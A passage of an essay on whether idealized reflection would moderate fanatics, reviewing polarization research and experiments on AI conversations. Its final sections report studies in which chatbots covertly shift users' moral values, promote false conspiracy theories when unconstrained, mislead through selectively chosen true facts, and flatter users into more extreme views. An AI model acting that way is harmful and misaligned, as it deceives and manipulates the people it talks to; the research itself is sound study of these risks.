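Even if a fanatic did agree, or someone else ran the procedure on him without asking, Althaus and co-authors think his idealized preferences could still be terrible. Someone who believes that God has revealed the whole truth sees nothing to gain from knowing more, and regards any revision as heresy. Becoming more like the person he wished he were might make him more devout and zealous, not more thoughtful or kind. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier note by Althaus, argues that fanatical ideologies would resist idealization because they forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. A fanatic who obeyed that ban while reflecting could work out what his creed requires in new circumstances, but could never question whether it was true.

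The essay also argues that many fanatics want vindication more than truth, so they try to change the world when it contradicts their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently acted in part to make predictions in the Torah come true. Althaus has suggested elsewhere that some fanatics with access to advanced AI might decide that giving up their beliefs would be the greatest possible evil, and use the AI to make reality match those beliefs.

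Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in a 2023 podcast interview, which Althaus's note quotes at length. He said some people will build an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it". He thought such users would not be safe even if the AI went beyond their literal instructions and did what they would have asked for with the AI's knowledge, because some people would still intend to do nasty things if they knew more.

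Althaus and co-authors show how painful the truth could be by imagining the leader of a theocratic state who gains control of a superintelligence in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. An honest AI would have to tell him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. The essay asks whether an AI that cared about his interests would spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

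The example is more worrying for an AI that tries to please its user than for CEV. In CEV the AI consults a model of the leader as he would be if he knew the truth, even if the real leader would hate to hear it. The informed leader might ask the AI to be gentle with his former self, but he would have no obvious reason to want heretics to suffer for a belief he had dropped. The AI might then let the real leader keep a comforting illusion without persecuting his neighbours. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow human aspirations instead of human flaws, objects that a CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception. The paper would instead require honesty, accuracy and lawfulness whatever anyone's idealized self wanted.

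A fanatic's wish to be more zealous may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's hope of outgrowing hatred begins as part of a myth about celestial beings of pure energy. The AI counts the hope because it predicts that Fred would keep it, and feel it more deeply, after learning that the myth was false. By the same test, if a believer wants to be more devout only because he thinks God demands it, the wish will count only if God does demand it.

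But Yudkowsky also wanted a person's volition to include only the desires and parts of their personality that they would want included, and he has the AI settle this early in the process. If the AI asks the believer as he is now, he may exclude his curiosity and his pity for heretics, and the AI will extrapolate what is left. If it asks a better-informed version of him, that version may already have lost his faith, and the real believer will say that he never agreed to this. The essay doesn't settle which version should answer.

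### A fixed value or a mistaken belief

Yudkowsky's treatment of stubbornness gives a test of whether a fanatic's refusal to consider error is part of his values. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and believes it is in box A. He refuses to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. If he would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty, his volition is muddled. He wanted the diamond all along, and his refusal only protected a mistaken belief about where it was.

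Two believers could refuse to hear any criticism of their scripture for different reasons. The first obeys it because he thinks God wrote it. He would feel cheated if he learned that a forger had written it to enrich himself, so he wants to obey God, and the scripture is his box A. The second values loyalty to the scripture no matter who wrote it. If he learned of the forgery, he would feel no regret and would only wish that nobody had told him. Idealization could lead the first believer to give up his demands, but the second would keep his, much like the fanatic who defeated Hare's argument by accepting his own death.

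The two believers are hard to tell apart from outside. Amir's wish to fulfil prophecy looks like a wish to force reality to fit his beliefs, but he may have thought that God wanted people to help fulfil it. If so, he was acting on a factual belief, and better information could in principle have changed his mind. Likewise, most creeds that forbid doubt give a reason, for example that doubt leads to damnation, and that reason can be false. The second believer may therefore be rare, although someone who has spent a lifetime defending a creed could come to value loyalty to it for its own sake.

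Althaus and co-authors suggest designing ways of learning that favour no conclusion, and inviting fanatics to use them by arguing that if the fanatics are right, more knowledge can only prove it. The first believer might accept. But Althaus and co-authors admit that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe, so a fanatic could agree to such a process and finish it with the same beliefs.

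### What people say about faith and evidence

Surveys suggest that many people who are not fanatics also give evidence a limited role. Althaus and co-authors cite Pennycook and colleagues (2020) for the claim that around 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence. The underlying result is weaker, because 19.2% of participants leaned towards disagreeing with a set of statements, such as one that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs, rather than rejecting evidence altogether. Each of these participants had an average score below the midpoint of the scale.

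The essay also cites the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, as finding that 30% of Americans would keep their religious beliefs when science conflicted with them. More than half of people in Iran and more than 90% in Pakistan agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts, and that their own religion is the only acceptable one. Blasphemy can carry the death penalty in both countries, which may discourage people from giving other answers.

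These answers don't show how many people resemble the second believer. Someone who trusts scripture over science usually thinks scripture is the more reliable guide to the truth. That is a belief about where the diamond is, and full information would correct it if it were wrong. But the figures suggest that many people would refuse to take part in a process that treated their scripture as open to question.

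The survey on eternal punishment is harder to interpret, even when limited to the roughly one-third of respondents who passed its checks. Althaus and co-authors tested two statements besides the one about creating hell. For each, they counted only people who also chose "forever" and condemned at least 1% of humanity.

| Statement | United States, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
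|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, people should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Many respondents contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% of those who passed the checks agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% gave all three answers. Only 13% of Pakistani respondents passed the checks, so careless answers may explain much of the gap between Pakistan and the other Muslim-majority countries. Stricter checks, which left 748 people across the six countries, made the results slightly less punitive. The samples came from online panels and did not represent whole populations.

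People who wanted hell created were also more likely to say that some sources of knowledge are always right and that nobody should doubt them. They may therefore be somewhat less willing than others to reconsider that wish, though the correlation was modest (0.32).

Nobody asked the respondents to reflect, so the survey can't show how many would still have these wishes after idealization. Some may have thought of hell as a deterrent, which they wouldn't need if AI could prevent crime. Others might give up the wish on religious grounds. Christianity and Islam reserve eternal judgement for God, and Althaus and co-authors expect most believers to see a man-made hell as blasphemy.

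A person can also disown the wish. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky has described in detail his fantasy of torturing Hitler, and insists he would never want to act on it. CEV would presumably leave the fantasy out of his volition, as it leaves out Fred's wish to kill Steve. The AI would not have that reason to remove the same fantasy from someone who considers it righteous.

### Whether conquerors are easier to deal with

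A ruler who only wants an empire has no scripture to protect, so he has less reason than a fanatic to fear reflection. In the exchange about the Mongols under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reply defending the essay added that a "pure conqueror" has no motive to make anyone suffer forever.

The reader who had raised the Mongols thought this missed the main danger. He argued that the Mongols and the European colonial powers did so much harm because they were far stronger than their victims, and that ideology had little influence, since they would have done harm anyway. The other side answered that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States dominated the world, were unusually peaceful. They thought the values of whoever holds power matter most. The reader replied that a powerful agent's values can always change,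 so it is safer to spread power out.

The model of sharing and fighting supports both. At equal strength, a conqueror without hatred is much easier to satisfy than a group with extreme hatred (24% of the resources against nearly 44% in the earlier example). But a conqueror with a 95% chance of winning wants 76%, far more than the weak fanatics do, even though he is open to compromise.

Idealization might still improve a conqueror. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an online forum post, disputes the idea that the traits people associate with evil, such as those of a dictator or a ruthless chief executive, ruin a person's ability to reflect. Its author thinks that extrapolating such a person would give a better result than extrapolating a random non-human mammal or a current AI language model. That is a low standard, and the author accepts that even humans might diverge radically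 as they reflect. The argument also assumes that the dictator is idealized. A dictator or fanatic with an obedient superintelligence could skip the reflection and tell it what he wanted that day.

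## Do more information and more discussion polarize people?

A long reflection would expose people with totalizing values to facts they had avoided and arguments from neighbours they had never met. Many psychologists once expected such exposure to harden people's views, largely because of an experiment on 48 students.

### The death penalty experiment

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and invited back 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure. Each student read about two studies that Lord, Ross and Lepper had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The student first saw a card with a study's result and said how it had changed their views. They then read about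 the study's methods, its critics' objections and the replies, wrote down what they thought of the study, and said again how their views had changed.

Both groups rated the study that agreed with them more highly. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than that of the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Reading both studies apparently pushed the groups further apart. Afterwards, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

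After reading only the result cards, both groups had moved towards each study's findings. They moved back after reading the criticisms and writing their comments, the part of the experiment most like reflection.

However, the researchers asked the students how much they thought their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after. Someone who has just found fault with a study that contradicts their view may feel more convinced without actually being so. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on arguments about violent video games, notes that later researchers also found polarization when they asked people to describe their own change. When they measured people's actual attitudes, they found no polarization, and if anything the two sides moved closer together.

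The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student saw the same mixture. In 2014 Guess and Coppock gave that mixture to 118 people online and got the same result, with supporters and opponents reporting shifts of 2.6 and 3.1 points in opposite directions. But they also randomly assigned other people to see two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, or some other combination, bringing the total to 686 participants, according to the paper's later *Errata*. Compared with two studies against deterrence, two in favour raised belief in it by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents, so people had evidently learned from studies they disliked.

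Their support for the death penalty changed less. The same difference in evidence moved supporters by about 0.7 points and opponents by 0.2, and the opponents' change could easily be chance. Many opponents presumably think the state shouldn't kill people even if doing so would deter murder. Similarly, a believer who learned that heretical temples do no harm to public order might accept this and still want the temples closed.

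Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that a few people polarized after seeing mixed evidence, moving from a moderate view to a more extreme one. Their data also suggested that thinking about the topic could change people's attitudes without any new information.

### Does skill make it worse?

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested a more worrying possibility, that people who reason well use their skill to defend what they already believe. In their experiment (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*), about 1,100 American adults read a table of results. For some, the table showed what happened to patients who did or didn't use a new skin cream.

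| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. A quick reader sees that the largest number is 223 and wrongly concludes that the cream works. Most participants got the answer wrong, but those who had done well on a numeracy test did better than the rest.

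Other participants were told that the same numbers came from a study of whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had more or less crime. These participants did better when the right answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the most numerate. The most numerate seem to have checked the arithmetic only when they disliked the quick answer.

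If this held generally, idealized reflection would be unlikely to moderate a fanatic, because better thinking would help him find better excuses. But *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) reports no good evidence for the pattern. People again favoured answers that suited their politics, but this bias did not increase with numeracy as the theory predicts. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, used questions about immigration and also found biased answers, but did not find more polarization among the most numerate. So people do read numbers in a partisan way, but it is doubtful that skill makes this worse. All three experiments also tested only whether people could read a table, not whether the table changed their minds.

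### The search for backfire

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that American forces had found such weapons. This became known as the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested for it on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce it. People's factual beliefs generally became more accurate, even when the correction embarrassed their own side.

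Correcting a belief may not change much else, though. In later work with Nyhan and Reifler, Wood and Porter showed people fact-checks of statements by Donald Trump. His supporters accepted the corrections and liked him as much as before.

Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in attitudes as well as beliefs. Besides the death penalty experiment, they ran one on the minimum wage and one on gun control, which began days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The three experiments gave 24 estimates of how information affected people with different starting views. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the information, although only 11 were clearly different from zero. People hardly changed their views on gun control, which was then the subject of intense national argument.

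In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) reanalysed or repeated many more experiments of this kind and concluded that people with opposed views usually move in the same direction by similar amounts. In one experiment, people read a Republican senator's newspaper article supporting a flat tax. Support for the tax rose by 1.1 points among Republicans and 0.5 among Democrats on a seven-point scale. A typical message shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of that shift remains ten days later.

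*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) tested whether people polarize on the issues they care about most, since a defender of the older view could object that few people care deeply about tax rates. Participants named the issue that mattered most to them, and a language model wrote arguments against their position. Most had held the view for over four years, and on average they rated its strength at 6.8 out of 7. A passionate but civil rebuttal still lowered that rating by about half a point. In two further experiments, people read a rebuttal that attacked them. For example, someone who wanted free public universities read that it was time to stop expecting handouts. These people became more extreme on scales that measured things like their willingness to make sacrifices for their position.

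Hostility therefore seems to matter more than disagreement. Ginges and colleagues found a similar reaction to offers of money among moral absolutists in Israel and the Palestinian territories, who probably took the offers as an insult.

Research from 2025 mostly supports the same conclusion. Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025), in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, gave people a large set of facts for and against gun control and a small payment for learning them. People learned facts on both sides and became more moderate, and the effect was still detectable a month later. But Hutmacher (2025), reviewing research on willful ignorance, finds a widespread tendency to avoid, disregard or dispute information that contradicts one's beliefs. These findings are compatible because unwelcome evidence usually moves people a little when they take it in, but outside a laboratory many would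 never read it.

### Moving together without meeting

Two sides that move in the same direction by the same amount end up as far apart as they started. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book by political scientists, Diana Mutz asked why anyone should then expect consensus. Others said that in real life the two sides see different information, which could drive them apart even if both would respond to any given message in the same way. Coppock also leaves out cues about which party or group supports a policy, which can move people in opposite directions. John Sides doubted how much persuasion without such cues matters if most politics is full of them. Andrew Little thought that wishful reasoning might weaken the effect of evidence without reversing it, so the absence of backfire doesn't show that people reason fairly.

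These are good reasons not to expect agreement about values, but a settlement requires less than that. In the earlier model of sharing and fighting, a deal exists only if the two sides' levels of hatred multiply to 1 or less. Suppose the levels are 1.5 and 0.8, for a product of 1.2. If some shared experience lowers each by 0.2, the product falls to 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. The gap between the two sides is still 0.7, but they can now divide the universe. Information that raised both sides' hatred, such as news of an atrocity that each blamed on the other, would make a deal harder.

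### How careful people can move apart

Psychologists often treated polarization as proof of bias. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, used a formal model to work out when polarization distinguishes biased learners from unbiased ones. The standard for unbiased learning is Bayes' rule, under which a person multiplies the odds they gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

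Suppose Ada and Ben each think it 50% likely that a rival sect has given up its weapons, and a newspaper then reports that it has. Ada thinks the report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and her confidence rises to 80%. Ben suspects that friends of the sect run the newspaper and would be most eager to print this story if the sect still had weapons to hide. He thinks the report is only half as likely if the claim is true, so his odds fall to 1:2 and his confidence to 33%.

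Both have applied the rule correctly, and more information of the same kind will push them further apart. If two more newspapers print the story, and Ada and Ben regard each of them as they regarded the first, she will reach 98% and he will fall to 11%. Coppock gives a more extreme example of a conspiracy theorist who treats film of a moon rocket taking off as further proof of a hoax, because NASA would broadcast such film to make the hoax convincing.

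Learning how the newspaper behaves would help Ada and Ben far more than reading another story. The table shows what each would then conclude from the first report.

| What they learn about the newspaper | Likelihood ratio | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 for Ada, ½ for Ben | 80% | 33% |
| It is right nine times out of ten | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| It would print this story whatever the truth | 1 | 50% | 50% |
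| It is wrong nine times out of ten | 1/9 | 10% | 10% |

They agree completely here because they started with the same probability. If Ada had started at 90% and Ben at 10%, a report from a newspaper they both knew to be right nine times out of ten would take her to 99% and him to 50%. A second, independent report would take him to 90%. Someone who started at 0% or 100%, as a fanatic does, would never move. If Ben refused to believe whoever checked the newspaper's record, they would first need to settle whether the checker was reliable.

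In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), the cognitive scientists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp explain when it can be rational for two people to move further apart after seeing the same evidence. If they agree about how likely the evidence is under each answer, it has to move them in the same direction. They can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as whether a source is honest.

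Evidence against a religious belief can strengthen it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave teenage girls in a church youth programme an invented report of evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Among those who had professed their faith, the few who accepted the report as true believed more strongly afterwards. This may have been simple defensiveness, but if a creed predicts that its followers will face slander and tests of faith, a follower should expect hostile reports and may reasonably count them in the creed's favour.

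The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended a different kind of polarization in a 2008 paper. People look harder for flaws in a study that contradicts their beliefs, as scientists do with an anomalous result. If they find a real flaw, they have a good reason to give the study less weight, even though they might have found an equally serious flaw in a study they liked. The order in which people see the evidence can therefore affect what they end up believing. But Kelly thought that once people know they scrutinize selectively, they should become less confident in their conclusions. An idealized believer would know this about himself, and could go back and examine the evidence that supports his view just as hard.

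Kevin Dorst, also a philosopher, argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that people can even foresee that they will polarize. He told participants that a coin toss would decide whether they saw a string of letters that could be completed to make a word, such as P_A_ET (planet), or one that couldn't. Heads meant a word for half the participants, and tails meant a word for the other half. Anyone who spots a word knows how the coin landed, but anyone who doesn't may have missed one, so they stay closer to 50%. On average, the first group became more confident of heads and the second more confident of tails, although they all knew the coin was fair. Searching a study for flaws is rather similar, since finding a flaw is decisive but finding none leaves you unsure.

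Dorst's argument depends on people being rightly unsure how to interpret a failed search. Someone who sees 100 strings, 50 of which hide a word, might spot 30 of the words. Of the other 70 strings, 20 hide a word, so this person should be 29% confident that any given one does. If they knew their own record well enough to say 29%, their average confidence over all 100 strings would be exactly 50% and they would not drift. Learning how reliable one is can therefore stop polarization, just as information about the newspaper did for Ada and Ben. Without such information, two believers could reason carefully for a long time and move steadily apart.

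### Like-minded groups

A long reflection would involve a lot of discussion, and people who talk mainly to those who agree with them tend to become more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization. In 2005 he, Reid Hastie and David Schkade had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in ten single-city groups of about six. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the answers they gave anonymously afterwards. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

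Part of the explanation is that a group whose members lean one way mostly produces arguments for that side, so even a perfectly open-minded member would hear a lopsided sample. Members may also adopt a slightly stronger version of the group's view because they want the others to think well of them. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, found evidence that people also become more extreme partly by repeating their own opinions.

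Myers and Twenge's textbook *Social Psychology* says that many conflicts grow because people on both sides talk mostly to others on their own side. Plans that let each creed reflect separately would recreate these conditions. A sect that spent a century discussing its neighbours' worship only among its own members could end up with a more extreme version of its old demands.

### Deliberative polls

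James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to avoid this. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and send them briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. Participants talk in mixed groups with trained moderators, and they also question experts who disagree. They don't have to reach a joint decision, and they give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

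Fishkin's largest American test of partisan division, *America in One Room*, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group answered the same questions from home. Many of the proposals that most divided the parties lost support from the side that had favoured them. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also felt more warmly towards the other, by more than ten points on a 100-point scale.

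These changes are far larger than those from reading an article, but it's hard to know what caused them. The participants received information, talked to opponents, and spent days eating and travelling with them, and some may have given the answers they thought a reasonable person would give. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the participants still voted differently from the control group a year after the event, and attributed this to greater interest in politics. This is evidence of a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that the parties stayed closer together on policy.

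Deliberative polls are perhaps the nearest thing to an experiment on idealized reflection. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues judge these polls by whether they bring people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would have after unlimited reflection with unlimited information. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so the researchers checked for signs of distortion. In 21 polls, they found that the views of small groups did not routinely become more extreme, more uniform or closer to those of their socially advantaged members. Fishkin is one of the paper's authors, but the contrast with Colorado is still striking, which suggests that the make-up and rules of a discussion matter more than its length.

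People might not choose this kind of discussion for themselves. According to *Unnecessarily divided* (2026), people routinely avoid talking about their differences and prefer to discuss their views with people who agree with them, even though civil conversations with opponents reduce polarization more than they expect.

### How far this applies to fanatics

Almost everyone in these experiments was an ordinary citizen, usually answering questions about policy after a few minutes or days. Hardly any of them believed they would be damned or lose their family if they changed their mind. Members of violent movements may believe both, so they need separate study. Fanatics would also be the least likely to agree to spend a weekend with people they consider heretics.

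The evidence on people with extreme but ordinary opinions is mixed. Guess and Coppock looked separately at people with extreme views on the minimum wage and found that they also moved in the direction of the information. But ISSEP's *Facts Won’t Save Us*, an article from a society for existential psychology, describes 2025 experiments by Małgorzata Kossowska and colleagues in which people near the middle of the political scale changed their beliefs the most when challenged, and those towards either end changed less. Neither result shows extremists becoming more extreme, but if moderates moved and extremists didn't, a long reflection would leave the extremists more isolated.

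The most famous account of truly committed believers is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and colleagues. They joined a small group near Chicago whose leader predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. According to the book, when no flood came, the members believed more firmly than ever and began trying to convert others. In 2025 Thomas Kelly (not the philosopher) published a study of newly opened archives that contradicts this. He reports that the group had been seeking converts long before the date, that the researchers had interfered in its affairs, and that most members gave up their beliefs soon afterwards. If he is right, even these believers responded to evidence in the usual way, though few creeds make predictions that are so easy to check.

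## Do conversations with AI loosen extreme beliefs or harden them?

In most polarization experiments, everyone in a group reads the same few facts. A chatbot can respond to the reasons one person gives for a belief, for as long as that person wants to argue. It can also agree with whatever they say. How well AI advisers help people with totalizing values reflect depends a lot on whether they challenge those people or humour them.

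### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported experiments on 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. One group then spent about eight minutes discussing the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, instructed to talk them out of it. A control group talked to the same model about a neutral topic.

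The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. It had not risen again ten days or two months later. Most participants still leaned towards their theory, though. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, against 2% of the control group. The conversations had less effect on people who said the theory was important to how they saw the world. Among those who rated its importance highest, belief fell by about 6 points, which is only just distinguishable from no effect.

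*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out why it works. The effect survived when people knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the AI kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without giving evidence against the conspiracy theory. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, telling some of the 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert made no significant difference. So people seem to respond to the facts, whoever presents them. But *Just the facts* also found larger effects among people who were more open-minded, and fanatics are not open-minded.

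*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on beliefs closer to a fanatic's. Each of the 1,224 American participants endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some debated the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and others talked to the same model about working from home. A third group read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debate lowered belief by 13 points more than the chat about working from home, and by 9 points more than the warning. About half of the effect remained a month later.

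The participants' reasons varied so much that no single leaflet could have addressed them all. Sixty percent of the claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians, each came from only one person.

Although the participants believed these theories, only 266 of them, about a fifth, rated Jews unfavourably at the start. The debate did not change how favourably participants saw Jews on average, but among those 266 it raised favourability by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the control group, so false beliefs were apparently sustaining some of the hostility. It is unclear whether this effect lasted. A simple comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference, but with so few people it could easily have missed one. The debate also changed beliefs less among the most antisemitic participants.

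An AI adviser can also be wrong about the facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a 2026 experiment about the murder of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In 34 conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered.

### Changing opinions and moral judgements

A conspiracy theory is mostly a claim about what happened, so evidence can count directly against it. AI seems to have less influence on political loyalties. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments in which a six-minute conversation moved American voters' support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly four points out of 100.

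In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) built a chatbot to make opinions more moderate. In the first experiment, with 811 American adults, it tried to persuade both supporters and opponents of aid to Ukraine that the United States should keep its support at the current level. Polarization was about 20 percentage points lower than in a control group, and the effect was still detectable a month later. But the control group's chatbot had instructions to make people more confident in the opinions they already held, which may account for part of the gap. Walter also chose in advance the position the chatbot argued for, so the result doesn't show where people would end up if they reflected freely.

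Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with a written list of arguments and with human persuaders who earned a bonus if they succeeded. All three reduced polarization by about 10 points. By contrast, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Walter gave the chatbot and the humans the same arguments, which may have removed the AI's main advantage, its large stock of facts.

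Chatbots can also moderate strongly held views. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots argued against the political views on which each participant was most polarized. The participants became less polarized. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) asked 469 Americans to argue with an AI, either for or against their own side. Those who defended their own side moderated their views more in the short term. This is surprising because people who repeat their opinions in a like-minded group tend to become more extreme, though here the AI argued back.

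Some experiments test values closer to those that matter for a settlement. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, found that conversations tailored to people's own moral outlook increased support for transgender rights. Such support is a view about how other people should be allowed to live, so it's more like tolerance of a neighbour's worship than a belief about who shot President Kennedy.

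However, AI can move moral judgements in the direction its designers choose. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from utilitarian principles and the other from moral rules that nobody may break. Each group moved toward its chatbot's view. Right after the conversations, the groups' utilitarian inclinations differed by 0.98 standard deviations, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.73.

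These differences are far larger than the tiny shift Rehren found from encouraging people to think harder. The comparison is only rough, because Lyu and colleagues set two opposed chatbots against each other and tested people on the same dilemmas they had discussed. Still, someone who reflects with an AI adviser may reach conclusions that depend more on the adviser than on the reflection. A utilitarian adviser might turn an exclusivist into a maximizer, while one that argued from rules might lead the same person to respect the neighbours' rights.

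People may not notice a chatbot changing their moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly set up to make them stricter or more lenient. It succeeded in both directions, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. Participants remained unaware of the attempt to persuade them, and they rated the chatbot as no more or less convincing than one that wasn't set up to change their minds.

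### When the AI argues for a falsehood

If AI persuades people with facts, true beliefs should have an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

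| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When allowed to lie, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. GPT-5.2 was an exception. It mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for them.

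The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the AI later corrected its false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But an AI usually won't correct itself if whoever set it up wants people to believe the falsehood.

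Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims greatly weakened the case for the theories, but some of the effect remained because an adviser can mislead people by selecting true facts. Suppose ten facts bear on whether a sect is planning an attack. Four of them each double the odds that it is, and six each halve the odds. Someone who starts at 50% and learns all ten should end at 20%. If the adviser mentions only the four alarming facts, the same person ends at 94% without hearing anything false. They could correct for this if they knew that the adviser had left out six reassuring facts, but people seldom know this about an adviser they trust.

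### Advisers that flatter

Chatbots can be one-sided even without instructions from a propagandist, because many tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. But people consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, while they considered the disagreeable one highly biased.

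The flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme by giving them one-sided facts. Its praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, so a company could remove the praise and still leave most of the harm.

Flattery also affects how people treat those they have quarrelled with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the users had deceived someone or broken the law. In one of their experiments, described in a 2025 preprint, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI. Even one conversation with a flattering AI made them less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. This could make settlements harder. The moral absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues studied softened when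 the other side made a painful concession, and people who feel wholly in the right are unlikely to offer one.

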